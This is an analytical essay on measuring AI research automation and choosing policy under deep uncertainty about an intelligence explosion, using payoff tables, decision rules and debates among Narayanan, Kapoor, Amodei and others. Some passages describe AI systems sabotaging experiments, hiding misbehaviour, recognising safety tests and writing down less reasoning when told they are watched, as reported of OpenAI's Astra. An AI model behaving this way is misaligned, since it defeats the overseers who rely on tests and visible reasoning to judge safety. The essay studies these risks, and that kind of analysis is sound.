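*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators. Some concern the speed of progress, including the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and trials that compare AI systems, people and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Others track how far automation has gone, such as how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs and which actions AI may take without human approval. Several concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour. These oversight indicators matter for safety but provide little information about r.

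The paper recommends combining the indicators, because a change in one often has several possible explanations. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research staff and $2 billion on compute. If its compute spending doubles the next year and its staff spending stays the same, compute's share of the total rises from 67 to 80 per cent. The company might be running AI agents instead of hiring, or it might be running larger experiments. A breakdown of how it used the compute would show which. Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so the paper suggests that companies report them to governments in confidence, with perhaps only industry-wide totals made public.

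Disclosure is mostly voluntary. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available information as patchy and existing benchmarks as insufficient for forecasting automated research. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors.

### Experiments on research teams

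Labour, compute and algorithms all grew together in the past, so even better accounts of that period couldn't separate their effects. An experimenter can separate them by changing one at a time. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each discovers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both labour and compute, which would more directly test σ, a measure of how easily one replaces the other.

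The size of the change matters a lot. If labour and compute start with equal weights and compute stays fixed, the standard formula gives the following increases in research effort.

| Labour multiplied by | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 35 |

Doubling the number of researchers would show whether extra labour helped at all, but could barely distinguish a σ of 0.5 from one of 2.58. Suppose equally equipped teams typically differ in output by a factor of two. An experiment that doubled labour would then need more than 2,000 teams in each group to distinguish a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1 by the usual statistical standards. An experiment that multiplied labour by ten would need about 25 teams in each group.

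No company can give 25 teams ten times as many human researchers, but it could give them AI agents, which Cunningham and colleagues propose as a cheaper substitute. Agents would also make the test more relevant, since the workforce in an intelligence explosion would consist of AI. A company could spend even less by asking its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. But the table suggests that even accurate answers about doubling would be little help in predicting the effect of a hundredfold increase.

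Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones, because one experiment at today's scale wouldn't show whether experiments need more compute as frontier models grow. A full test needs enough compute for a frontier run, so only a few companies could do it. Their third proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, they would consider a software-driven explosion less likely.

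A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's post doubts that such experiments are feasible and would rather study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for many examples or its inability to keep learning. Those studies would help forecast when full automation arrives, but not whether progress speeds up afterwards.

### Whether a warning would come in time

In the 17-month calculation based on figures from Chan and colleagues, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31 per cent. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, during which progress would speed up from about 6-fold a year to about 11-fold.

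Estimates of the present rate of progress already differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to 10-fold, and those in Epoch AI's wider collection vary far more. As a growth rate, 10-fold a year is 2.1 times as fast as the 3-fold used in the calibration. In the model, the true growth rate would take about ten months to rise by that factor, and would reach ten times its initial value seven months later. An observer who compared one group's estimate from before the explosion with another group's from after it began could easily mistake the acceleration for a difference in method.

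Repeating the same measurement would be much better, even if it were biased, because a constant bias would not hide a change. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around an estimate of 1.9 gives some idea of the precision possible with internal data. If the relative error stayed the same, METR could distinguish a speed-up of about 27 per cent from none, so it might just detect the first 31 per cent. But METR measured a change over a year, and 4.5 months of data would probably give a wider interval.

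Reporting delays make the problem worse. After 12 months in the model, progress is 2.7 times as fast as at the start. If a report on that month appeared three months later, progress would already be 4.8 times as fast as at the start. A quarterly report would be adequate for most of the first year but badly out of date by the end.

False alarms are likely too. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about Claude Mythos Preview, considers whether the model's jump in capability came from its larger size, and suggests that progress might then return to a slower pace. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looks for signs of acceleration in several places and finds similar ambiguities. For instance, revenue at the leading companies seemed to be accelerating, but mainly because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. He also considers the price of renting compute,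 which should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. Companies can't hide this price, but it would also rise if chip factories had problems.

Indicators can also suggest a slowdown that has not happened. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing hardware assigned to Astra-class training fell by 59 per cent in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but other models took up about 85 per cent of what Astra had lost. A regulator who monitored only the most capable model would have seen a sharp slowdown, even though total training barely changed.

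The earliest useful warning would probably come from measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, before faster growth shows up in test scores. Cunningham and colleagues call for randomised trials of how much extra capability adds to researchers' productivity. A company could give some teams its newest model and others an older one. If the models were one ECI point apart, the productivity gain at the threshold would be only about 15 per cent, which is hard to detect. If they were five points apart, productivity at the threshold would more than double. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain per point was approaching the threshold, although the threshold itself would still depend on the return to research.

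Such a trial could give months of warning if automation advanced gradually, but much less if one new model could take over the tasks that had been holding research back. CSET concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, so governments may have to decide how to prepare before any indicator is clear.

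## Probability and choice under deep uncertainty

A government that has to act before the indicators are clear can estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion or use a decision rule that doesn't require one. Economists have disagreed for a century about when such a probability is meaningful. The answer depends largely on what the decision-maker doesn't know.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

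In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. His examples of risk include fire insurance and champagne bottles that burst in the cellar. Nobody can tell which bottles will burst, but a producer loses about the same share every year and can add the loss to the price as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory faces uncertainty in Knight's sense, because there are too few similar cases to count.

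Knight's manufacturer still has an opinion about the odds. He estimates how the expansion will turn out and judges how far to trust that estimate. People often base that second judgment on how often the same manager has been right about other things. Those who trust superforecasters on AI because of their past accuracy reason the same way.

Keynes (1937) drew a similar distinction in *The General Theory of Employment*. In his sense of the word, the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in 20 years' time were uncertain, the weather was only moderately uncertain, and roulette was not uncertain. He saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability for the war or the copper price: "We simply do not know." People still have to act, so they treat the present as a good guide to the future, accept current prices as a correct summary of future prospects, and copy one another. Keynes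 warned that beliefs with so little support can change suddenly and violently.

Ambiguity is a milder kind of ignorance, in which people know the possible outcomes and something about the odds, but not enough to settle on one probability. The classic examples come from Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. In the one that the economics teaching site EconPort calls an alternative formulation, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball wins $100. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. If the choice is instead between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", most prefer "black or yellow", because they know that 60 of the 90 balls win. No set of probabilities fits both choices:

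- Preferring red to black requires P(red) > P(black).
- Preferring "black or yellow" requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and therefore P(black) > P(red).

Ellsberg regarded such choices as deliberate and orderly. People who make them act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, but they don't expect the worst.

Someone betting on the urn at least knows how many balls it holds and what a win is worth. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, use "deep uncertainty" for situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of the outcomes. An intelligence explosion raises all of these problems. Whitfill and Wu's data fit one model in which a shortage of compute hardly matters and another in which it stops the explosion, and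 there are no agreed odds on which is right. A state that expects to win a race may also welcome an outcome that its rival dreads.

### One decision under three rules

Suppose a government can let AI companies automate their research at full speed, make them do it in stages, or halt the work. Each invented score below combines everything the government cares about. The three outcomes describe how AI progress would respond to automation at full speed. Under a halt, nobody finds out which outcome would have occurred, so the score is the same for all three.

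| Policy | Fizzle | Moderate acceleration | Explosion | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 60 | −200 | −200 | 225 |
| Staged development | 80 | 55 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Halt | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 |

The maximin rule picks the policy with the best worst score. That is the halt, since 25 is better than 20 or −200.

Under minimax regret, the government chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available for the same outcome. If the government halts and progress would have fizzled, it scores 25 instead of a possible 100, a regret of 75. Staging never scores more than 20 points below the best policy, so it is the minimax regret choice.

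Expected value weights each score by its probability and adds up the results. If the moderate acceleration has a 30 per cent chance and the explosion has a probability of p, the fizzle has the remaining 0.7 − p, and the expected values are

- proceed: 100(0.7 − p) + 60(0.3) − 200p = 88 − 300p
- staged development: 80(0.7 − p) + 55(0.3) + 20p = 72.5 − 60p
- halt: 25

Proceeding is best if p is below 15.5/240, or about 6.5 per cent, and staging is best above that. Halting is never best here, since staging has an expected value of 30.5 even if p is 70 per cent, the highest it can be.

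The three rules therefore give different advice from the same scores, and each relies on something that the government might get wrong.

Expected value requires probabilities, though they needn't be precise. In METR's pilot survey, superforecasters gave a threefold acceleration an 8 per cent chance and experts gave it 20 per cent. If those were also their odds of the explosion in the table, both groups would choose staging, and resolving their disagreement wouldn't change the policy. Expected value also assumes that the scores can be averaged, so that a 10 per cent chance of losing 200 points is as bad as losing 20 for certain. If proceeding into an explosion scored −20,000 instead of −200, the threshold would fall from 6.5 per cent to 0.08 per cent, so the government would need to know whether the risk was above or below one in 1,300.

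Maximin needs no probabilities because it considers only each option's worst case. In this example it gives up 55 points in a fizzle and 30 in a moderate acceleration to gain 5 in an explosion, even if the chance of an explosion is one in a billion. Its recommendation also depends on which disasters the table includes. If the table had another column in which a rival state goes ahead and dominates any country that halted, the halt might have the worst score of all.

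Minimax regret is less extreme, but adding a policy that the government would reject can change which of the other policies ranks best. Suppose an official proposes a crash programme of defences that would score −50 in a fizzle or a moderate acceleration and 120 in an explosion. Its largest regret is 150, so the government rejects it. But the best possible score in an explosion is now 120, which raises the largest regret of staging to 100 and that of the halt to 95. The government therefore switches from staging to halting, although it has learned nothing new about either.

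### Whether a choice hides a probability

Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, would say that a minister who chooses staging has implicitly given odds on an explosion, even if the minister says that nobody can. Given these scores, someone who maximises expected value and prefers staging to proceeding must think that an explosion is more than 6.5 per cent likely, and refusing to state a probability only makes that judgement harder to criticise.

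The statistician Leonard Savage published the formal version of this argument in 1954. He proved that anyone whose choices satisfy seven conditions acts as if they assigned each event a single probability and maximised expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much they value each outcome. One condition is that a payoff shared by two options shouldn't affect the choice between them. People violate this condition with Ellsberg's urn when they change their preference after yellow is added to both bets, which gives each bet the same extra way to win.

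Bayesians have a good answer to the urn. A person who is free to bet on either black or yellow can toss a coin to decide which, and will then win with a probability of one in three whatever the mixture, the same as for red. They therefore have no reason to avoid the unknown colours. But this works only because the bettor can choose the colour, whereas a government can't choose whether an intelligence explosion will hurt it or help it.

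The minister can also point out that minimax regret leads to staging without using any probability, so a single choice doesn't reveal one. A Bayesian would object that the crash programme reverses the minister's ranking of staging and halting for no good reason. This objection is strong, but it doesn't supply the missing probability. Someone who accepts all of Savage's conditions still has to choose between 2 per cent and 20 per cent, because both satisfy them.

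### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to risk estimates

Even if every rational person assigns a probability to an event, it doesn't follow that anyone else should act on it. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this objection to estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a democratic government has to justify burdensome restrictions to the people affected, such as those who would lose access to freely downloadable AI models. A forecaster's estimate of 10 per cent doesn't justify a restriction unless the forecaster can explain how they arrived at it.

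One way to estimate a probability is to look at how often similar events have happened. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species or the effects of the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither provides information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

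Probabilities can also come from a reliable theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how technology and governments will develop.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. An AI expert at the 75th percentile put it at 12 per cent, at least 100 times the figure given by a superforecaster at the 25th percentile.

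A good track record may be almost no evidence of skill with rare events, so it doesn't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster, who always gives the true probability, and a cautious one, who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. Under the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the perfect forecaster would score better.

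That number is so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions. By rough calculation from the same assumptions, about 100,000 questions would be enough if the forecasters all answered the same ones, or about 1,000 if every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1 per cent. The practical conclusion still holds, because nobody has 1,000 questions about events that resemble human extinction.

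Their claim that forecasters inflate the risk is less convincing. One of their reasons is that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. A forecaster who finds one in a million and 2 per cent equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting about 1 per cent. But 1 per cent is also the right number for calculating expected value, since it is the average of the two. Reporting 1 per cent would be a mistake only if readers thought the forecaster had good evidence for that number in particular.

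Lempert and colleagues make a more political objection, that parties to a decision who have different interests will each choose the probabilities that support the policy they already want. Asking for probabilities may then lead them to argue about those instead of the policy, without bringing them closer to agreement.

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful even for such events and can be useful in policy. A summary posted under the piece gives two reasons: stated probabilities show who has been consistently right about AI progress, and they can complement scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since they support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, where a track record is informative. The host of Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't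 Inform Policy??* (2024), accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. This misses their point, which is that governments shouldn't rely on probabilities with so little evidence behind them. They don't object in principle to putting a probability on a unique event.

The most damaging reply to the essay is a comment posted under it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. The commenter asks how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The commenter agrees but thinks the policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

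Another commenter asks what the probability is conditional on. An astronomer can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody deflects them, and compare it with the cost of deflection. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Someone who says 5 per cent may be assuming that governments will act. If a government then decided that 5 per cent was too low to act on, the estimate would no longer apply. The payoff table avoids this problem because its probability is conditional on going at full speed, but real surveys rarely specify the policy so exactly.

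An intelligence explosion is in some respects easier to forecast than extinction. Its early stages would be measurable, and many estimates of its probability are in the tens of per cent, so the argument about tiny probabilities hardly applies. But as with extinction, no forecaster has a record of predicting such events.

### A range instead of a number

A forecaster who can't defend a probability of 5 per cent or 15 per cent for an intelligence explosion may still be able to defend "between 2 and 20 per cent". Imprecise probability is the theory of reasoning with such ranges, or more generally with sets of probability distributions. The ranges can be interpreted as betting prices. If a ticket pays $100 in the event of an explosion, this forecaster would buy it for less than $2, sell it for more than $20, and decline to trade at prices in between. Savage's ideal agent would have a single price,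 and would buy below it and sell above it.

The government compares policies by calculating their expected values at every probability in the range. With the probability of moderate acceleration still at 30 per cent, the results at the two ends of the range are as follows.

| Policy | Explosion at 2% | Explosion at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 82 | 28 |
| Staged development | 71.3 | 60.5 |
| Halt | 25 | 25 |

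Halting is worse than both other policies throughout the range, so the government can rule it out without agreeing on a number. Proceeding is better than staging at 2 per cent but worse at 20 per cent, so the two policies are incomparable under the theory.

A small bonus for one option would break a tie, but it may not make incomparable options comparable. If every score for proceeding rose by 5 points, the threshold would move only from 6.5 to 8.5 per cent, which is still inside the range, so the policies would remain incomparable. This can lead to bad sequences of choices. A government with the improved version of proceeding could switch to staging, since it isn't worse, and later to the original version of proceeding, since that isn't worse than staging. It would then have a policy 5 points worse in every case than the one it started with, even though each switch was permissible given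 its probabilities. To prevent this, it has to remember what it gave up or adopt a further rule.

Another rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is higher, which favours staging by 60.5 to 28. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a more flexible rule, which takes a weighted average of each option's highest and lowest expected values. On these figures, a government would proceed only if it gave the highest value a weight of more than about 75 per cent. Ellsberg drew on this idea to explain the choices from his urn. The weight expresses optimism or pessimism, and no measurement of AI progress could show which weight is correct.

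The ends of a range can also be as controversial as a single number. If one adviser puts the chance of an explosion at 2 to 20 per cent and another puts it at 7 to 20, the second range rules out proceeding and the first doesn't. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. An official can then report that staging is best unless the chance of an explosion is below 6.5 per cent, and people who disagree can debate whether it is.

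### Searching for conditions in which a plan fails

Robust decision making, a method developed at the policy research organisation RAND, starts with a proposed plan instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer model to test the plan under hundreds to millions of combinations of values for the unknown quantities, and look for combinations in which it does badly. They then revise the plan and test it again. They want a plan that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the future they consider most likely.

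Lempert and colleagues tried this on the problem of combining economic growth with environmental protection in the twenty-first century. They simulated possible futures with a model called Wonderland, and RAND experts stood in for groups with different opinions. No fixed near-term policy did well enough across the range of futures. The researchers next examined policies that set an environmental milestone, and looked for the future in which one of these policies did worst. They then tested a "safety valve" policy. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes a safety valve for climate policy as a mechanism to ensure that emissions fall without reductions becoming too expensive.

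They also looked for the future in which the safety valve performed worst, and compared incomes and death rates in poorer countries under the safety valve with those under a different policy. At this stage, analysts can bring probabilities back in a more manageable form. They can ask how likely the few bad futures would have to be before another plan became preferable, rather than estimate the odds of every possible future.

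The method still requires a judgement about which futures to include. Lempert and colleagues call a future plausible if no available information refutes it. They admit that without information to exclude any futures, the set would contain everything imaginable and support no conclusion about policy. This is a serious difficulty when applying the method to an intelligence explosion, since the data rule out neither a σ near zero nor an r of 3. An analyst who leaves out a future as too far-fetched has made a judgement of probability without writing it down. Someone also has to decide what counts as doing reasonably well, and for whom.

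### Plans that change at a preset trigger

Policies that hold up well in such searches are often adaptive, meaning they change in response to new information. The planner can specify signposts, which are observations that signal a need to change course, and decide in advance how to respond to them. Shell's managers had worked through a scenario in which oil prices collapsed. Lempert and colleagues report that this helped the company react more nimbly when prices did collapse in the early 1980s.

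Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose AI policies that suit a range of risk estimates is an informal version of robust decision making. A small calculation with the standard model shows how a more formal search for such policies might work. Suppose a government lets companies automate research but will halt the work once software progress is twice as fast as before automation. It takes six months to measure the change, publish the result and enforce the halt. The plan fails if progress becomes ten times as fast as before automation before the halt takes effect.

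As in the earlier calculations, software doubles every 4.5 months before automation, and β is 1.01. The search varies r and the size of any immediate jump in the pace of progress when AI takes over. The table gives the value of r above which the plan fails.

| Delay from trigger to halt | No jump | Fivefold jump | Tenfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.11 | fails at any r |
| 3 months | 2.31 | 1.23 | fails at any r |

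With no initial jump, the plan works at an r of 1.39, the average used by Chan and colleagues, but fails at their highest central estimate of 1.9. Reducing the delay to three months would make the plan work at 1.9 too. The shorter delay would help much less if progress initially jumped fivefold, because the trigger would be reached on the first day and the pace would then only have to double for the plan to fail. With a tenfold jump, the plan fails immediately, even if r is below 1 and progress would soon have faded.

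The search therefore identifies a weakness that a forecast based on r = 1.39 would have missed. A government worried about a large jump could use an earlier trigger, such as the share of research that AI does without human help, and require companies to stop for a review before they automate the rest. It could see that the earlier trigger protected against a jump without knowing how likely one was, but it would need some idea of the likelihood to decide whether the protection was worthwhile.

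Triggers can go off by mistake. If the measurements are noisy, a trigger sensitive enough to catch a fast explosion will sometimes cause a halt during a fizzle. In the payoff table, a halt in a fizzle scores 55 points lower than staging. A less sensitive trigger causes fewer false alarms but leaves less time to act. The government can choose between them using expected value, maximin or minimax regret, but it will face the same disagreements about probabilities and scores.

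People may also behave differently once they know where the trigger is. If a company must stop work when AI does 80 per cent of its research, it has a reason to define "research" in a way that keeps the figure below 80. A government that promised to halt when progress reached twice its old pace may reconsider if the new models are earning record profits and a rival state has not stopped.

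## Whether ignorance supports caution, waiting or inaction

People who agree that nobody can forecast an intelligence explosion still disagree about what to do. Some want governments to slow AI development, or at least prepare to. Others want better evidence before anyone makes rules. A philosophical argument also seems to leave every policy equally unsupported, because nobody knows what the eventual effects of any of them would be.

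### The argument for caution

The argument for caution has three premises: the unknown quantities might have disastrous values, some of the resulting losses would be permanent, and preparation takes longer than an explosion would allow. If all three hold, governments should act before anyone has measured r or σ.

Disastrous values are hard to exclude, since the data are compatible with an r of 3. But an r that brought new weapons forward by a decade would probably bring new medicines forward too, so the unknown values could bring benefits as well as harms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still wants to slow down. The possibility of very good or very bad outcomes supports slowing down only if one also accepts the premise about permanent losses.

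*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, explains why permanence matters. A developer who leaves a canyon wild this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but can't easily restore it after flooding it. If people might learn more about the land's value in the meantime, leaving it wild has an extra value, called option value, because they can still use what they learn. This is true even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks.

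Suppose a government is deciding whether to let AI take over AI research. Doing so brings a benefit of 100 if people keep control of the systems and a permanent loss of 150 if they don't, and the chance of losing control is 30 per cent. If the government must choose now or never, it should go ahead, because the expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25. But suppose it can wait a year and find out whether the systems are controllable, though the delay reduces the benefit to 90. It will then go ahead only if they are, and the expected value rises to 0.7 × 90 = 63.

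The gain from waiting comes entirely from learning. If the government learned nothing in that year and then went ahead, the expected value would be 18. Waiting is worthwhile here if the chance of learning the answer exceeds about 16 per cent. Amodei reasons similarly when he says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers would learn a great deal from today's models in an extra year or two.

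The gain from waiting also depends on the loss of control being permanent. If the government could undo it for a total loss of 20, going ahead at once would be worth 64, slightly more than waiting.

Option value doesn't automatically favour the slower policy, because delay can also cause permanent losses. Patients may die while a cure is a year late, and a country that lets a rival overtake it may never catch up. If waiting a year in the example carried a chance of losing a further 150 to a rival, it would be better to go ahead once that chance exceeded about 25 per cent.

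Those who favour caution can reply that if the benefits of AI would otherwise last for a century, a one-year delay gives up about 1 per cent of them, while a permanent loss of control gives up nearly all. The delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk of losing control by roughly 1 percentage point. But someone who discounts future benefits by 5 per cent a year, and expects them to continue indefinitely, would want a reduction of nearly 5 points. Neither figure includes the risk from rivals.

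The precautionary principle turns this sort of reasoning into a rule. Under its weak form, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective precautions against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger form forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form forbids every option, including the precautions, because they all carry risks. Banning nuclear power, for instance, may mean burning more coal. The principle seems to provide guidance only because people apply it to some risks and overlook others.

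Sunstein's objection defeats any argument of the form "AI might be catastrophic, therefore stop", because stopping might be catastrophic as well. It has much less force against the weak form of the precautionary principle. Sunstein proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Under it, governments take cost-effective steps against the worst outcomes and account for the risks those steps create.

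Chan and colleagues argue that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so governments should prepare them in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Haste can also lead to riskier decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who helped negotiate the end of the Cuban missile crisis and believed that the Americans would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

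MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that governments shouldn't leave preparation to future AI, even if it would be better at preparing than we are, because some of the problems will arrive before any AI that people can trust to solve them. Other solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before advanced AI arrives. Two states might sign such an agreement while neither knows which will be ahead, but that ignorance won't last, and a state with a decisive lead would have little reason to sign.

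### The argument for waiting

The case for waiting also has three premises: that rules governments write in ignorance will often be wrong, that wrong rules are hard to repeal, and that evidence will arrive in time to write better ones.

A law based on a compute threshold could cover too few models or too many. Suppose it covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a developer could train an equally capable model with 1/27 of the compute and avoid the law. If the government set the limit low to prevent this, it might regulate harmless models during those years. A legislature can avoid some of these mistakes by regulating procedures instead, for example by requiring a company to report serious incidents whatever the size of its models.

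Bad rules may last because somebody benefits from them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would shut out its competitors. Freedom Bunker's sympathetic article *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling government approval of new models a "DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices known for their queues. A legislature can give a law an expiry date, but the companies that benefit from the law will lobby to renew it.

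This argument has the same structure as Arrow and Fisher's, which is that one should learn more before making a commitment that is hard to undo. Amodei and Sacks disagree about whether that commitment is building AI that people may be unable to control, as Amodei thinks, or creating a regulator that nobody will be able to abolish while China takes the lead, as Sacks thinks. A legislature can vote to abolish a regulator, however unlikely that is, so creating one is the more reversible of the two. Losing a technological race is harder to classify, because some countries that fell behind have caught up and others have not.

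The weakest premise in the case for waiting is that evidence will arrive in time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, society can control it easily but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are obvious, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a town can easily plan around buses before it builds its suburbs, but fifty years later, when the traffic problems are obvious, residents depend on their cars.

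An intelligence explosion would shorten the time between these two stages. Ord warns that larger jumps in capability between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI. He also thinks self-improvement would probably speed up AI development more than it would speed up safety research or public deliberation.

Evidence about safety may become less reliable as models become more capable. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half the time that it was in a safety test, so its good behaviour in the tests was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. When Astra was warned that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and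 the company released it.

Collingridge advised choosing policies whose mistakes people can easily discover and correct, and his dilemma doesn't show that the earliest rules are the best. According to Amodei, waiting was reasonable in 2023 but no longer reasonable by 2026, once there was something worth studying.

### Resilience

A government can also try to limit damage without predicting what will cause it. Narayanan and Kapoor develop this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which argues for resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected developments and recover from them. They recommend reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, helping software developers use AI to find security flaws, requiring companies to report harmful incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. They oppose keeping powerful models in the hands of a few approved companies, because a failure at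 one of those companies would affect everyone.

People can justify some measures without agreeing on how likely an intelligence explosion is. Suppose a programme of hospital and vaccine capacity costs 5, and is worth 8 if AI develops slowly and 40 in an explosion. It is worth more than it costs in either case. A programme that costs the same but is worth 100 in an explosion and nothing otherwise is justified only if the probability of an explosion is more than 5 per cent.

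If the government can afford only one of the two, it should choose the specialised programme over the resilient one once the probability exceeds about 12 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice therefore suits people who think an explosion is unlikely, or who have no idea how likely it is, better than people who think it is likely. Resilience also helps only if somebody remains in a position to recover. Better hospitals would save lives in a pandemic that AI helped to start, but they would not restore human control over AI.

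### The argument for inaction

The argument for inaction begins with the claim that whether an act is right depends on all its consequences, however distant. Nearly all of those consequences are unknown. On this argument, then, no act is better supported than any other, and the government has no reason to do anything about AI.

James Lenman gave the best-known version of the first two steps in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman's life. Sparing her seems good, but she is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Acts that affect who is born change the whole later population, and their effects spread indefinitely. Even a small act, such as delaying someone by a minute, may change which child they conceive.

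Lenman was arguing against consequentialism, the view that only consequences determine what is right. He thought its failure to guide action was a reason to reject it, and he didn't conclude that people should do nothing. Someone who instead thinks governments have special duties to protect their citizens from foreseeable harm can reject the argument's first step.

The final step fails even for a consequentialist, because doing nothing about AI also has unknown effects that last for centuries. Cluelessness therefore supports inaction no more than it supports anything else. It also leaves AI companies without a justification for building their next model. If a government doesn't act, it leaves the decision to those companies, and the long-run effects of their choices are just as unclear.

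Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), showed that the middle step treats two kinds of ignorance as one. Suppose you help an elderly woman across the road. You delay some traffic, which may change who is born and eventually cause or prevent a war. But you have no reason to think a war is more likely if you help than if you don't, because every story in which helping leads to disaster has an equally plausible counterpart in which not helping does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and argues that the unknown effects cancel out in the expected value, so you can act on what you do know.

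In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons to expect the distant effects to be good and real reasons to expect them to be bad, with no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is donating money for bed nets that prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, which changes the size of the population, and this could help or harm later generations through mechanisms that people can describe. These possible effects are not symmetric, so they do not cancel out.

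Not knowing r isn't an example of either kind of cluelessness, because both concern the effects of an act, while r describes how AI research responds to effort whatever the government does. A planner can still work out how each policy would perform at each value of r. The earlier search for conditions in which a halt fails did this and showed that a shorter delay is better at every value where the delay matters. Simple cluelessness applies to some other effects of AI policy. For example, a new reporting law will change who works late and which children they later have, but a government can ignore those effects.

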